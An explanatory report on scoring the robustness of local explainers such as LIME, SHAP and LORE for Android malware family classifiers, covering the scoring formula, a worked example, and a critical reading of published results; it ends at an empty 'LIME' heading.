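# Robustness scores for local explanations: comparing explanations within and between classes

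## Local explanations and what it means for them to be robust

A robustness score for local explanations is a way to judge methods that explain the decisions of machine-learning systems. It compares a method's explanations with one another, which should be similar for inputs the system puts in the same class and different for inputs it puts in different classes. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) proposed the score in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. Security analysts use these classifiers but often cannot tell why one has flagged a particular program.

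### From an app to an explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, using rules that a training procedure works out from examples whose class is known. Each input must first be turned into numbers. Fan and colleagues described every app by 295 yes-or-no features. Of these, 259 record whether the app's code calls a particular function of the Android system, 33 record whether it requests a particular permission, and 3 concern intents, which are bundles of information describing an action for the phone to perform. A feature has the value 1 if the app contains the item and 0 if it does not. For example, an app that requests SEND_SMS, the permission to send text messages, has a 1 for that feature. The resulting row of ones and zeros is the app's feature vector, which is the only information the classifier receives about the app.

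A malware family is a group of malicious programs that behave alike. Apps in the fakeinst family, for example, generally pose as installers for harmless software while sending text messages to premium-rate numbers. Given the feature vector of a fakeinst app, the classifier returns the name of a family, called the predicted label, which may be wrong. Fan and colleagues worked mainly with a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees (usually 100 in their case). On a collection of 8,407 malicious apps from 36 families, it named the right family for 91.5% of the test apps.

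The label alone does not tell an analyst which of the 295 entries mattered. Inspecting the classifier helps little, since a person can follow one small decision tree by eye but hardly the combined result of a hundred. This difficulty has led to interest in explainers, which are methods that explain a trained classifier's decisions. A local explanation covers one decision on one input, rather than the classifier's general behaviour.

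Local explanations of malware are usually either a ranked list of weighted features or a rule. In a list, a feature's weight is positive if the feature counted towards the label and negative if it counted against it. The analyst chooses a number k and keeps the top k features. As an example of a rule, the explainer LORE returned one with three conditions for a fakeinst app: the app requests SEND_SMS, lacks PACKAGE_ADDED (a feature related to newly installed apps), and does not call getSubscriberId, a function that reads the subscriber's identity number.

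Cutting the list at k matches how people use explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explainers. The participants typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and 21 of them described the set of top features as the most critical information they rely on.

### Five explanations of one decision

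The problem is that explainers do not return the same features for the same decision. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an app from a simpler task, in which the classifier labelled apps as either malicious or benign. It labelled this one malicious, and they explained that decision with LIME, Anchor, LORE, SHAP and LEMNA. They set LIME, SHAP and LEMNA to report five features each. Anchor and LORE produce rules whose length the user cannot control.

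| Explainer | Explanation of the label "malicious" |
|---|---|
| LIME | getSubscriberId, BOOT_COMPLETED, getDeviceId, READ_SMS; against: addView |
| Anchor | present: getSubscriberId, READ_PHONE_STATE; absent: onCreateView, onClick, getMetrics, loadUrl, setContentView (dialog) |
| LORE | present: getLine1Number, getCid; absent: loadData, GET_ACCOUNTS |
| SHAP | CHANGE_WIFI_STATE, getLine1Number; against: READ_SMS, SEND_SMS, getLastKnownLocation |
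| LEMNA | READ_SMS, SEND_SMS, setContentView (pop-up), getMetrics, sendTextMessage |

No feature appears in all five explanations. The most common is READ_SMS, the permission to read text messages, which appears in three. Four of the ten possible pairs of explainers, including the pair Anchor and LORE, have no features in common. SHAP and LEMNA overlap the most, with two shared features, but they give those features opposite signs. An analyst reading LEMNA's list would conclude that the app looked malicious because it can read and send text messages, but from SHAP's list would conclude that it looked malicious despite this.

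The app was not unusual. Fan and colleagues took five collections of malware, ranging from 1,260 to 9,133 apps, and trained classifiers on each, both to detect malware and to identify its family. For every test app, they averaged the similarity between the five explanations, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average stayed below 0.3 on every dataset for all the values of k they tried between 1 and 20. It rose with k at first and levelled off once k passed 5. For two lists of five features, a similarity of 0.3 lies between the scores for one shared feature and two.

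Practitioners outside malware analysis also encounter this problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree.

The five explainers compute different quantities, so their low agreement does not imply that four of them were wrong about the app. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods compute the same quantity. LIME's weights are the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around the app, while an Anchor rule is a set of conditions that, with high probability, is enough to keep the label unchanged. Both could be correct and still name different features. The low agreement does show that the choice of explainer matters a great deal and that an analyst needs a reason for choosing one.

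The most direct way to choose an explainer would be to compare its explanations with what makes each app malicious and keep the explainer that comes closest. For Android malware, nobody has such a reference for each app. Fan and colleagues point out that even expert analysts cannot accurately identify all of a sample's malicious behaviours, and that writing reference explanations by hand is slow and error-prone. Such a reference would also describe the app, not necessarily what the classifier relied on. Fan and colleagues therefore used properties they could measure without a reference, two of which concern whether an explainer's output stays the same when it should.

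### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers have used "robust" and "stable" for several such properties, sometimes interchangeably. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta et al., 2023) reports no agreement on what robustness means for explanations, and notes that some authors use "sensitivity" for much the same idea. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and lists seven desirable properties. The two closest to robustness and stability are "continuity", which concerns similar inputs, and "consistency", which concerns repeated runs. Three properties need to be distinguished by what changes between one explanation and the next.

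Robustness can be tested with **a small edit to one input**. The tester keeps the classifier fixed and alters the input slightly, usually without changing the predicted label. For the fakeinst app, the tester could switch one of the 295 entries from 0 to 1 and generate a new explanation. The edited app need not exist. This is probably the most familiar meaning of robustness. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) defines "stability, or robustness" as the property that insignificant changes to the input lead to only small changes in the explanation, and *DocXEval* (2026) measures it by adding random noise to an input and recording how much the explanation changes.

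Robustness can mean that the explanation of a fixed input changes little when the classifier is retrained with a trivial difference. Fan and colleagues call this property stability. They trained random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, which performed almost equally well, and compared the explanations of the same app across all four. For one app from the golddream family, LORE's four rules had an average similarity of only 0.186. The rule for the 99-tree forest included the condition that the app does not call sendTextMessage, while the rule for the 100-tree forest included the condition that it does, so one of the rules included a false statement about the app.

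In this kind of test, an explanation may change because the retrained model relies on different features, rather than because the explainer is unreliable. Fan and colleagues checked for this by ranking the features in each forest by information gain, which measures how much a feature helps to separate the classes. The top ten were nearly the same in all four forests. The problem is serious when the models are less similar. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on 20 datasets and found that, when two models made the same prediction, their top three features differed in at least one place in 76.8% of cases. Its controls showed that the differences came from the models themselves.

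**Different inputs of the same class.** The tester gathers all the apps that the classifier has labelled fakeinst, obtains an explanation for each, and measures how similar the explanations are, without editing any app or retraining anything. Fan and colleagues use the word "robustness" only for a score based on this comparison, and this report does the same from here on.

This kind of comparison does not fit neatly into the usual classifications of robustness tests. Mishra and colleagues sort tests into those that perturb the input, those that change the model and those that change the explainer's settings, and it belongs to none of these. Dembinsky and colleagues group it with the small-edit tests, because they see all of them as checking whether similar inputs get similar explanations and differing mainly in how they define similarity. Fan and colleagues also tend toward this view. They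 motivate their score with two remarkably similar medical images that receive very different explanations, and they treat the difference between two fakeinst apps as a "small perturbation". That seems a stretch, because two programs in one family can do the same harm through quite different code, and so differ in many of their 295 features at once. An explainer might give stable results when one entry flips but scattered results across a family, so evidence about small edits does not establish robustness within a family.

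Two other common uses of "robust" can cause confusion. One describes explanations that stay the same when a user reruns the explainer on the same input and model. Explainers that rely on random sampling can fail this test. In one setting on a credit dataset, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. The other use appears in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), which counts an explanation as robust only if different explainers produce it. By that standard, the app in the table above has no robust explanation.

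### Why agreement within a family is not enough

Analysts have a practical reason to want similar explanations across a family. The collection with 36 families has 752 fakeinst apps in its test set. If their explanations largely agree, an analyst can read a handful, learn what the classifier relies on to recognise fakeinst, and check this against what people already know about the family. Fan and colleagues did something similar with LIME in another of their collections. LIME's top-ranked features for fakeinst included SEND_SMS, RECEIVE_SMS and INSTALL_PACKAGES, which fits a fake installer that sends premium-rate messages. If the explanations differ widely, each one holds for a single app, and the analyst would have to read all 752.

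This reasoning assumes that the classifier recognises all members of a family by roughly the same features, which may not be true if the family contains several variants. Some overlap is still reasonable to expect, but LORE's explanations did not always overlap. For a second fakeinst app, LORE returned a rule with five conditions, none of which appeared in the three-condition rule for the first app, so the similarity between the two explanations was 0.

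Agreement within a family is also easy to fake. An explainer could print SEND_SMS, READ_SMS and getDeviceId for every app, without examining the app or the classifier. Any two fakeinst apps would then get identical explanations, so the within-class similarity would be 1, the maximum. The list would even look sensible to someone who knows what fakeinst does. But a golddream app would get the same list, so an analyst could not learn from it why the classifier chose one family over another.

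Real explainers are rarely that bad, but a weaker form of the fault is hard to avoid in malware, where many families share behaviours such as sending text messages. For example, LORE's rule for an app that the classifier placed in a different family, smsreg, was that the app requests SEND_SMS and lacks PACKAGE_ADDED. Both conditions also appear in the rule for the first fakeinst app, which gives a similarity of 0.8. Two apps from different families therefore had nearly the same explanation, even though the explanations for two apps from the same family had nothing in common.

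Dembinsky and colleagues call the missing requirement "contrastivity", meaning that explanations should be specific to their inputs, so distinct inputs should typically get distinct explanations. Fan and colleagues apply this idea to classes. Their score is an explanation's average similarity to explanations of apps with the same predicted label, minus its average similarity to explanations of apps with other labels. The explainer that always prints the same three features has an average similarity of 1 to both groups, so it scores zero, about the same as the expected score for picking features at random.

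## How the robustness score is calculated

Each robustness score applies to one combination of an explainer, a trained classifier, a set of test inputs and a value of k. The tester runs the classifier on every test input to get its predicted label, runs the explainer to get an explanation of each label, and then calculates the score by counting and averaging.

Producing the explanations takes most of the time. The collection with 36 malware families has 4,213 test apps, and so almost 8.9 million pairs of explanations, but each comparison involves only a handful of features. Fan and colleagues report that LIME needed about 1 second per app on this collection and LORE about 182 seconds. At that rate, LORE would take roughly nine days to explain the test set one app at a time.

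### Comparing two explanations

The tester cuts each explanation to its top k features. Write E(x) for the set of features that remain for an input x. The similarity of the explanations for two inputs, x and y, is their Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the summed lengths of the two lists:

sim(x, y) = 2 × |E(x) ∩ E(y)| / (|E(x)| + |E(y)|)

The symbol ∩ denotes the features in both sets, and the vertical bars denote the number of features in a set. The result is 0 if the lists share no features and 1 if they contain the same features. When both lists have k features, the formula reduces to the number of shared features divided by k, so with k = 5 the only possible values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

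The Dice coefficient ignores the order of the top k features and the size of their weights. Two lists with the same five features in opposite orders have a similarity of 1. Other similarity measures take order into account, so the choice of measure can affect how the explainers rank.

LORE's rules vary in length and averaged 3.7 conditions on the 36 families. If a rule has fewer than k conditions, Fan and colleagues keep all of them and use that number in the formula instead of k. They illustrate this by comparing the LORE and SHAP explanations of the "malicious" app in the table above. The arithmetic is the same as for the robustness score, although the score only compares explanations from the same explainer. LORE's rule has four features, one of which, getLine1Number, is also fourth in SHAP's ranking. At k = 4 the similarity is 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. At k = 5 SHAP's list has five features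 but LORE's still has four, so the similarity falls to 2 × 1 / (4 + 5) = 0.22.

Lists of different lengths always have a similarity below 1, so LORE's rules for the smsreg app and the first fakeinst app had a similarity of only 0.8, or 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), even though one contains everything in the other.

Anchor's rules for the 36 families had 14.3 conditions on average, so at k = 5 most of them lose more than half their conditions. Fan and colleagues do not say which conditions they keep, and a rule has no weights to rank them by, as a weighted list does.

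They also do not say whether two rules share a feature when one requires it to be present and the other requires it to be absent. Their golddream example shows that conditions match only if they name the same feature and give it the same value. If the opposite conditions on sendTextMessage counted as a match, the average similarity of LORE's four rules would be 0.253 rather than the published 0.186. For weighted lists, the formula taken literally counts a shared feature even if its weight is positive in one list and negative in the other.

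### From pairs of explanations to one score

For each test input x, the tester divides the other inputs into two groups. Call the inputs with the same predicted label same(x), and those with a different predicted label diff(x). The within-class similarity, S, is the average similarity between the explanation for x and those in the first group:

S(x) = (1 / |same(x)|) × Σ sim(x, y), adding up over every y in same(x)

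The between-class similarity, D, is the same average for the second group:

D(x) = (1 / |diff(x)|) × Σ sim(x, y), adding up over every y in diff(x)

The score for the single input x is the difference between the two:

r(x) = S(x) − D(x)

The explainer's robustness score, R, is the average of these differences over all N inputs in the test set:

R = (1 / N) × Σ r(x), adding up over every x in the test set

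D pools all the other classes, so for a fakeinst app, the second group contains the apps from the other 35 families. Every input has equal weight in R, so families with many apps influence the result more than small ones. Other ways of averaging would avoid this.

Fan and colleagues calculate the score only for classifiers that identify families. The formulas would also work with the labels "malicious" and "benign", but the reasoning behind the score would be weaker because apps in one family behave alike, whereas benign apps may have little in common beyond being harmless.

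### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose the test set has four apps, two with predicted label A and two with predicted label B, and k = 3. The table gives each app's explanation and the values calculated from it.

| Input | Top three features | S | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | SEND_SMS, READ_SMS, getDeviceId | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| A2 | SEND_SMS, READ_SMS, CALL_PHONE | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
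| B1 | getDeviceId, getMacAddress, addView | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| B2 | getMacAddress, addView, READ_LOGS | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |

The only other app in A1's class is A2, and the two share SEND_SMS and READ_SMS. Their similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.667, which is also S for A1 because there are no other similarities to average. To get D, the tester compares A1 with both apps in class B. A1 shares getDeviceId with B1, for a similarity of 0.333, and nothing with B2, for a similarity of 0. D is the average of the two, 0.167, so A1 scores 0.667 − 0.167 = 0.5.

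A2 has the same S but shares no features with either app in class B, so its result stays at 0.667. The two apps in class B also get 0.5 and 0.667. The robustness score is the average of the four results, (0.5 + 0.667 + 0.5 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.583.

The only feature in both classes, getDeviceId, lowers the score twice, once for A1 and once for B1. If B1's explanation had contained READ_LOGS instead, class B's two explanations would have been identical and shared nothing with class A. S would have risen to 1 for both B apps, D would have been 0 throughout, and the robustness score would have been 0.833.

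### What scores of 1, 0 and below 0 mean

A score of 1 requires S to be 1 and D to be 0 for every input. All apps with the same predicted label would need identical explanations, and no feature could appear in the explanations of two different classes. With many classes, there may not be enough features for this. Weighted lists for 36 families would need 36 separate sets of k features. With 295 features, that is possible only up to k = 8, because k = 9 would require 324.

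A score of 0 means that, on average, an explanation is no more similar to those of its own class than to those of other classes. Very different explainers can score 0. The explainer that prints the same list for every app has an S and D of 1, while one that picks five of the 295 features at random has an S and D of about 0.017.

The same ambiguity affects scores above 0. An explainer with an S of 0.9 and a D of 0.4 and one with an S of 0.5 and a D of 0 both score 0.5. In the first case, explanations within a class are nearly identical but also share a good deal with those of other classes. In the second, they agree only half as much as they could, but what they share is specific to the class. S and D are therefore worth reporting alongside the score, as Fan and colleagues do for each of the 36 families.

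A score below 0 means that explanations resemble those of other classes more than those of their own class. For example, if the three apps whose LORE rules appear in the previous section were the whole test set, the first fakeinst app would have an S of 0 and a D of 0.8, so it would score −0.8.

Such cases mostly cancel out in an average over many apps. No explainer can score −1, the lower end of the range given by Fan and colleagues, on a test set with at least two apps in every class. A score of −1 would require D to be 1 for every app, so any two apps in one class would both have the same explanation as an app in another class. The two would then have the same explanation, which would make S equal to 1 rather than 0. Across the five explainers and 36 families, the only negative family average in the study is −0.003.

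### Grouping by predicted label

The formulas group apps by the label the classifier returned, whether or not it was correct. A golddream app that the classifier mistook for fakeinst counts as fakeinst, so the tester compares its explanation with those of other apps labelled fakeinst to get S, and with those of apps with other labels, including golddream, to get D.

Grouping by predicted label makes sense for a test of explainers, since a local explanation is supposed to account for the classifier's decision, even when it is wrong. Suppose the worked example had a fifth app that belongs to class A but was labelled B by the classifier, and its explanation was getMacAddress, addView and SEND_SMS. Two of these features are typical of the explanations for class B, so the explainer seems to have identified what led to the mistake. Grouping by predicted label gives the app an S of 0.667 and a D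 of 0.333, for a score of 0.333. If the apps were grouped by true label instead, S and D would be swapped and the score would be −0.333, penalising the explainer for the classifier's error.

Grouping by predicted label also lets the tester calculate the score for apps whose true families are unknown. Lin and Chang (2021) kept this grouping in *Towards Interpretable Ensemble Learning for Image-based Malware Detection*, which adapts the score to classifiers that work on images of malware files.

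The drawback is that the argument for expecting similar explanations applies to true families, and an app that the classifier has put in the wrong family need not behave like the others there. Fan and colleagues' random forest misclassified about 358 of the 4,213 test apps in the collection with 36 families. On another of their collections, with 56 families, its accuracy was 81.4%, so it put nearly one app in five in the wrong family. If the misclassified apps have unusual explanations, a low score on such a collection could partly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

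### Whether an input is compared with itself

The worked example left A1 out of its own comparison group. It is unclear from Fan and colleagues' formula whether x should be left out. The formula defines the first group as the inputs with the same predicted label as x, and x has the same predicted label as itself. If the group included x, one of the similarities in the average would always be 1.

Comparing each input with itself would raise S by (1 − S) / n in a class of n inputs. The effect is negligible for fakeinst, which has 752 test apps, but large for small classes. In the worked example, it would raise S from 0.667 to 0.833 for every app, and the robustness score from 0.583 to 0.75.

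The published values imply that Fan and colleagues did not compare each input with itself. If they had, S could not be lower than 1/n for a class of n apps, even if no two apps shared any features. The fakeangry family has 8 test apps, so its minimum would be 0.125, but LEMNA's S for this family at k = 5 is 0.060. LEMNA's scores are also below the minimum for two families with 10 test apps each, lovetrap (0.062) and steek (0.040), as is Anchor's score for droidsheep (0.057), which has 7 test apps.

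This inference has a weak point, because the published sample counts appear to refer to true families while the formula uses predicted labels. If the classifier had wrongly placed many other apps in fakeangry, the class would be larger and the minimum lower. But to bring the minimum down to 0.060, it would have had to place about 17 apps in a family of 8 and make similar errors in the other three families.

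The figures for steek also fit the simpler reading. Ten apps form 45 pairs, and with five features per list, each shared feature adds 0.2 to a pair's similarity. Nine shared features across the 45 pairs give an average of 9 × 0.2 / 45 = 0.040, which is LEMNA's published value. LIME's value for the same family, 0.831, corresponds to 187 shared features out of a possible 225. If each app were also compared with itself, the average could be 0.828 or 0.832 but nothing in between.

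When only one test app has a given predicted label, leaving the input out of its comparison group makes the group empty, so S is undefined. Fan and colleagues do not say how they handle this. It is unlikely to matter for the 36 families, the smallest of which has 7 test apps. But another of their collections has 5,560 apps in 179 families, and they put half of each family in the training set, so a family with two apps has only one left for testing.

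## What five explainers scored on Android malware families

Fan and colleagues calculated robustness scores for LIME, SHAP, Anchor, LORE and LEMNA on five collections of Android malware from 2010 to 2018. LIME scored highest on every collection. They published exact figures only for the collection with 36 families, where the scores at k = 5 ranged from 0.611 for LIME to 0.144 for LEMNA. The work dates from 2020 and appeared in a journal in January 2021, so the results concern fairly old malware and conventional classifiers.

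### The malware and the classifier

The table lists the five collections. Accuracy is the share of test apps that the random forest placed in the right family.

| Collection | Families | Apps | Test apps | Period | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 49 | 1,260 | 627 | 2011–2012 | 97.6% |
| Drebin | 179 | 5,560 | 2,786 | 2010–2012 | 94.9% |
| FalDroid | 36 | 8,407 | 4,213 | 2013–2014 | 91.5% |
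| RmvDroid | 56 | 9,133 | 4,579 | 2014–2018 | 81.4% |
| AMD | 71 | 4,741 | 2,388 | 2010–2016 | 89.9% |

The dates for Drebin come from *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (Daoudi, Allix and colleagues, 2021), which re-examined the malware detector that goes with the collection. Fan and colleagues date the collection to 2011–2014. The AMD apps are a random fifth of each family in a collection of 24,650 apps, because explaining all of them would have taken too long.

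The five collections are not independent samples. Drebin contains every app in Genome, according to *DAEMON* (2020), a study of malware classification. Drebin also has many tiny families. The 24 families with at least 20 apps account for 4,783 of its 5,560 apps, leaving about five apps each for the other 155.

Two security researchers assigned the Genome apps to families by hand, based on what the apps do. The people who compiled the other four collections used VirusTotal, which runs more than 50 antivirus scanners, and accepted a family name if more than half the scanners agreed on it. A family in these collections is therefore a group of apps that antivirus companies call by the same name, and those apps may not all behave alike.

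Fan and colleagues used half of each family to train the classifier and the other half to test it. If a family had an odd number of apps, the extra one went into the test set, but a family's only app went into the training set. Fan and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates, which could be a problem. Malware authors often repackage the same code with new images or text, and Surendran (2021) found in *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* that almost half the apps in Drebin are exact copies of others, judging by the instructions in their code. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* that even distinct apps often give a classifier identical or nearly identical feature vectors.

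Duplicates are likely to raise the robustness score. If two apps have the same feature vector, a repeatable explainer gives them the same explanation, which increases S even if the explainer has found nothing that the rest of the family shares. Duplicates would raise the score less for an explainer whose results vary from run to run, such as LORE, so they could also widen the gaps between explainers.

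The 295 features come from FeatureSmith, a system that Zhu and Dumitraș built to find useful features by reading the research literature. According to *Automatic feature engineering* (2016), a post about the system, FeatureSmith searched 1,068 security papers for behaviours associated with malware and linked them to functions, permissions and intents that a program can detect in an app. The post counts 195 features for Android malware, and Fan and colleagues do not explain why they have 100 more. They acknowledge that the list might be outdated or incomplete, in which case even a good explainer would miss newer malicious behaviour. Before extracting the features, they removed common third-party and advertising libraries from each app's code to keep them from influencing the classifier.

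The main results come from random forests with 100 trees, one forest for each collection. Fan and colleagues also trained three other types of classifier, but the random forest identified families most accurately in all five collections.

Malware collections have since become much larger. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for studying how Android malware changes, covers more than a million apps and 1,380 families from 2013 to 2025. Classifiers still have a role. Tegegn and Rubin (2026) argue that large language models are too expensive to run on entire apps, which can amount to millions of tokens. They think these models are better used after a classifier has picked out the apps that deserve attention. They also list duplicates and wrong labels among the known biases in evaluations of such classifiers.

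### Results for the 36 families

These are the averages over the 4,213 test apps in FalDroid, with k = 5. Because of rounding, some scores differ by 0.001 from S minus D.

| Explainer | S (within class) | D (between classes) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| Anchor | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

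LIME's explanations for two apps with the same family label share 4.2 of their five features on average, compared with 2.3 for SHAP and 0.9 for LEMNA. LEMNA's explanations for two such apps would often have no features in common.

LIME also has the highest D. Its explanations for apps from different families share 1.1 features on average, compared with 0.5 for SHAP. But LIME's advantage over SHAP in S (0.388) is about three times its disadvantage in D (0.130), so it still scores well above SHAP overall. Fan and colleagues consider LIME's D acceptable because most malware has some behaviour in common. This seems reasonable for the average, but D reaches 0.356 for the pjapps family and 0.371 for iconosys. In those families, nearly two of the five features in a typical explanation also appear in the explanation for an app from another family.

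LEMNA's D of 0.035 is the lowest of the five, but picking features at random would give an even lower D. A low D is informative only if S is much higher, because explanations that have little in common with one another will also have little in common across families.

### Differences between families

The averages hide large differences between families, as the following selection shows.

| Family | Test apps | LIME | SHAP | Anchor | LORE | LEMNA |
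|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fakeinst | 752 | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.353 | 0.174 | 0.154 |
| plankton | 448 | 0.589 | 0.105 | 0.348 | 0.240 | 0.365 |
| kuguo | 179 | 0.615 | 0.181 | 0.303 | 0.199 | 0.523 |
| utchi | 143 | 0.844 | 0.812 | 0.430 | 0.281 | 0.158 |
| smsreg | 75 | 0.503 | 0.202 | 0.116 | 0.065 | −0.003 |
| fakedoc | 74 | 0.618 | 0.661 | 0.199 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| youmi | 57 | 0.542 | 0.097 | 0.195 | 0.142 | 0.201 |
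| smskey | 56 | 0.309 | 0.387 | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.110 |
| mobiletx | 41 | 0.637 | 0.875 | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.074 |

LIME is the most consistent. Its lowest score in any family is 0.309, for smskey. Its lowest S is 0.532, higher than Anchor's or LORE's in any family.

SHAP's scores vary the most, from 0.097 for youmi to 0.875 for mobiletx. It scores higher than LIME in 11 of the 36 families, but it has the lowest score of all five explainers in three others (plankton, kuguo and youmi). Almost all of this variation comes from S, which ranges from 0.214 to 1, while D stays between 0.063 and 0.187. So when SHAP scores low, it is because its explanations differ within the family, not because they resemble those of other families.

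SHAP beats LIME in 11 families, all fairly small. The largest, fakedoc, has 74 test apps, and the 11 together have 357, or about 8% of the test set. LIME leads in all the large families, and the five largest make up more than half the test set. The families where SHAP leads therefore hardly affect its overall score, and giving every family equal weight would narrow the gap between SHAP and LIME.

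SHAP's S of 1 for mobiletx means that all 41 apps had the same five features in their explanations. SHAP could have found a reliable signature of the family, or the apps could be nearly identical. Fan and colleagues do not report how similar the feature vectors within each family are, which would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the apps are nearly identical, the low S values for Anchor (0.175) and LORE (0.226) on the same apps are more informative than SHAP's high one.

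Fan and colleagues conclude from LEMNA's scores of 0.000 for fakedoc and −0.003 for smsreg that it fails to capture the core differences between malware families. Most of the results fit that conclusion, but for plankton and kuguo LEMNA is second only to LIME. These two families have 15% of the test apps and contribute over 40% of LEMNA's total. Without them, its average would fall from 0.144 to about 0.098. The two families also narrow LORE's lead over LEMNA to 0.010, which makes the lead look less secure than it is, since LORE scores higher in 27 of the 36 families.

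### The LORE example

Fan and colleagues use LORE as an example of how badly an explainer can do. Its rules had a similarity of 0 for two apps from the same family, fakeinst, but 0.8 for two apps from different families, fakeinst and smsreg.

The rule for the second fakeinst app helps explain how two apps in one family can have nothing in common. It includes the conditions that the app does not call getService, registerReceiver or getType and does not request GET_TASKS, a permission to see which apps are running. None of these conditions describes anything a fake installer does, and many apps from other families probably meet them too.

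Three apps are too few to show how often LORE does this. The test set has 752 fakeinst apps and 75 smsreg apps, which make 56,400 possible cross-family pairs, and Fan and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs. LORE's averages for fakeinst as a whole are less extreme, with an S of 0.242 and a D of 0.068, so its rules for two fakeinst apps are usually more alike than its rules for a fakeinst app and an app outside the family. But an S of 0.242 is low, and an analyst who reads rules one at a time could easily come across pairs like these.

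### Other collections and classifiers

Fan and colleagues published the scores for the other collections only as charts with a short description, covering values of k from 1 to 20. LIME has the best score on all five collections, though its score falls as k increases. SHAP does about as well as LIME on Genome but scores around 0.4 on what Fan and colleagues call "the other three" collections, although there are four others. Anchor, LORE and LEMNA stay below 0.4 throughout.

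The top of the ranking therefore seems to hold across collections, although LIME and SHAP are close on Genome. Fan and colleagues rank the explainers overall as LIME, SHAP, Anchor, LORE, LEMNA, but do not discuss whether the last three keep their places on each collection. On FalDroid, Anchor averages 0.271 and LORE 0.154, but LORE scores higher than Anchor in 11 of the 36 families, so a collection with a different mix of families could narrow the gap or even reverse their order.

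They also tested three other types of classifier:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an app according to the 10 training apps most similar to it. It identified 86.1% of the FalDroid test apps correctly.
- A support-vector machine, which separates classes by finding boundaries between them. Its accuracy was 91.1%.
- A neural network with three layers of 128 units, which is tiny by current standards. Its accuracy was 90.6%.

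Fan and colleagues report that the explainers' relative performance was nearly the same on these classifiers as on the random forest, though the scores changed. But LIME did well only when k was below 5, and the other four explainers scored poorly on all three classifiers. LIME's score of 0.611 at k = 5 therefore depends on the classifier and can't be assumed to be typical of LIME. The evidence that LIME is the best of the five is stronger than the evidence that its explanations are robust.

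### Whether all five explainers are weak

Fan and colleagues conclude that all five explainers have weak robustness. They call the scores "not high enough", which they take to mean that explanations of apps with the same label are easy to alter. But they never say what score would be high enough, and *XAI and Android Malware Models* (2024) reports that researchers still have no accepted criteria for evaluating explainers on malware.

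The lack of a threshold hardly matters for LEMNA and LORE. Within a family, LEMNA's explanations share fewer than one feature in five, and LORE's typically share about one condition. The main practical reason for wanting explanations to agree is that a reader could then learn from a handful of them how the classifier recognises a family, and these explanations share too little for that.

The conclusion is much less convincing for LIME. Within a family, its explanations share more than 80% of their features, and D accounts for a good part of the gap between its score and 1. A high D is a fault if it means that the explanations do not distinguish families, but it does not show that explanations of apps with the same label are unreliable. The results also do not show that any explainer's explanations are easy to alter, because Fan and colleagues did not alter any apps in this experiment.

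A threshold would also need to account for the highest score an explainer could reach on these apps. Even when explanations are accurate, variants within a family can limit S and behaviour shared between families can raise D. The best possible explainer might therefore score well below 1, and Fan and colleagues do not estimate how far below.

Daoudi and colleagues re-examined the malware detector DREBIN and found that its explanations were often inconsistent within a malware family. DREBIN is a linear classifier that takes its explanations directly from its own feature weights, without a separate explainer, so this is some evidence that the explainer is not always responsible for inconsistency. The comparison with Fan and colleagues' results is imperfect, because about 89% of the features DREBIN extracted from its original collection were network addresses and names chosen by developers,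 which can easily differ between two versions of the same malware. Fan and colleagues' 295 features are more general, so explanations based on them should agree more.

Scores from other studies don't help much either, even when they have the same name. Li and Gadyatskaya (2023), in *Evaluating Rule-Based Global XAI Malware Detection Methods*, report a robustness of 95.56% for SIRUS, a method that produces one set of rules for a whole collection of apps. This score is not directly comparable with LIME's 0.611, because they had to redefine the measure for methods that do not explain individual apps. They extract rules from overlapping groups of apps and measure how similar the sets of rules are. In their example, two consecutive groups differ by only one app at each end, so high similarity is expected. They also do not subtract anything for similarity between classes.

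## Why the explainers score differently

All five explainers treat the classifier as a black box, using only its output and not the trees in the forest. Each makes many altered copies of an app's feature vector, runs the classifier on them, and works out from the results which features matter for that app. The explainers differ in how they make the copies and in what they fit to the results.

| Explainer | Altered copies | What it fits | Where chance enters |
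|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The app with random features changed | A linear model | Choice of copies |
| SHAP | Combinations of features switched on and off | A linear model with weights from game theory | Choice of combinations |
| Anchor | Other rows of data, with some of the app's values written in | A rule, built one condition at a time | Choice of rows |
| LORE | Copies bred over ten generations | A decision tree | Crossing and mutation |
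| LEMNA | The app with random features set to zero | A mixture of linear models | Choice of copies and starting values |

Fan and colleagues suggest how each design might have led to its results, but they did not test these suggestions by changing only one component of an explainer. They mostly discuss stability and effectiveness (the share of apps whose predicted label changes when the tester alters the reported features). Their only comment on robustness is that the designers may have ignored it. Every link between a design and its S or D is therefore a conjecture, though their published figures support some links better than others.

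### LIME

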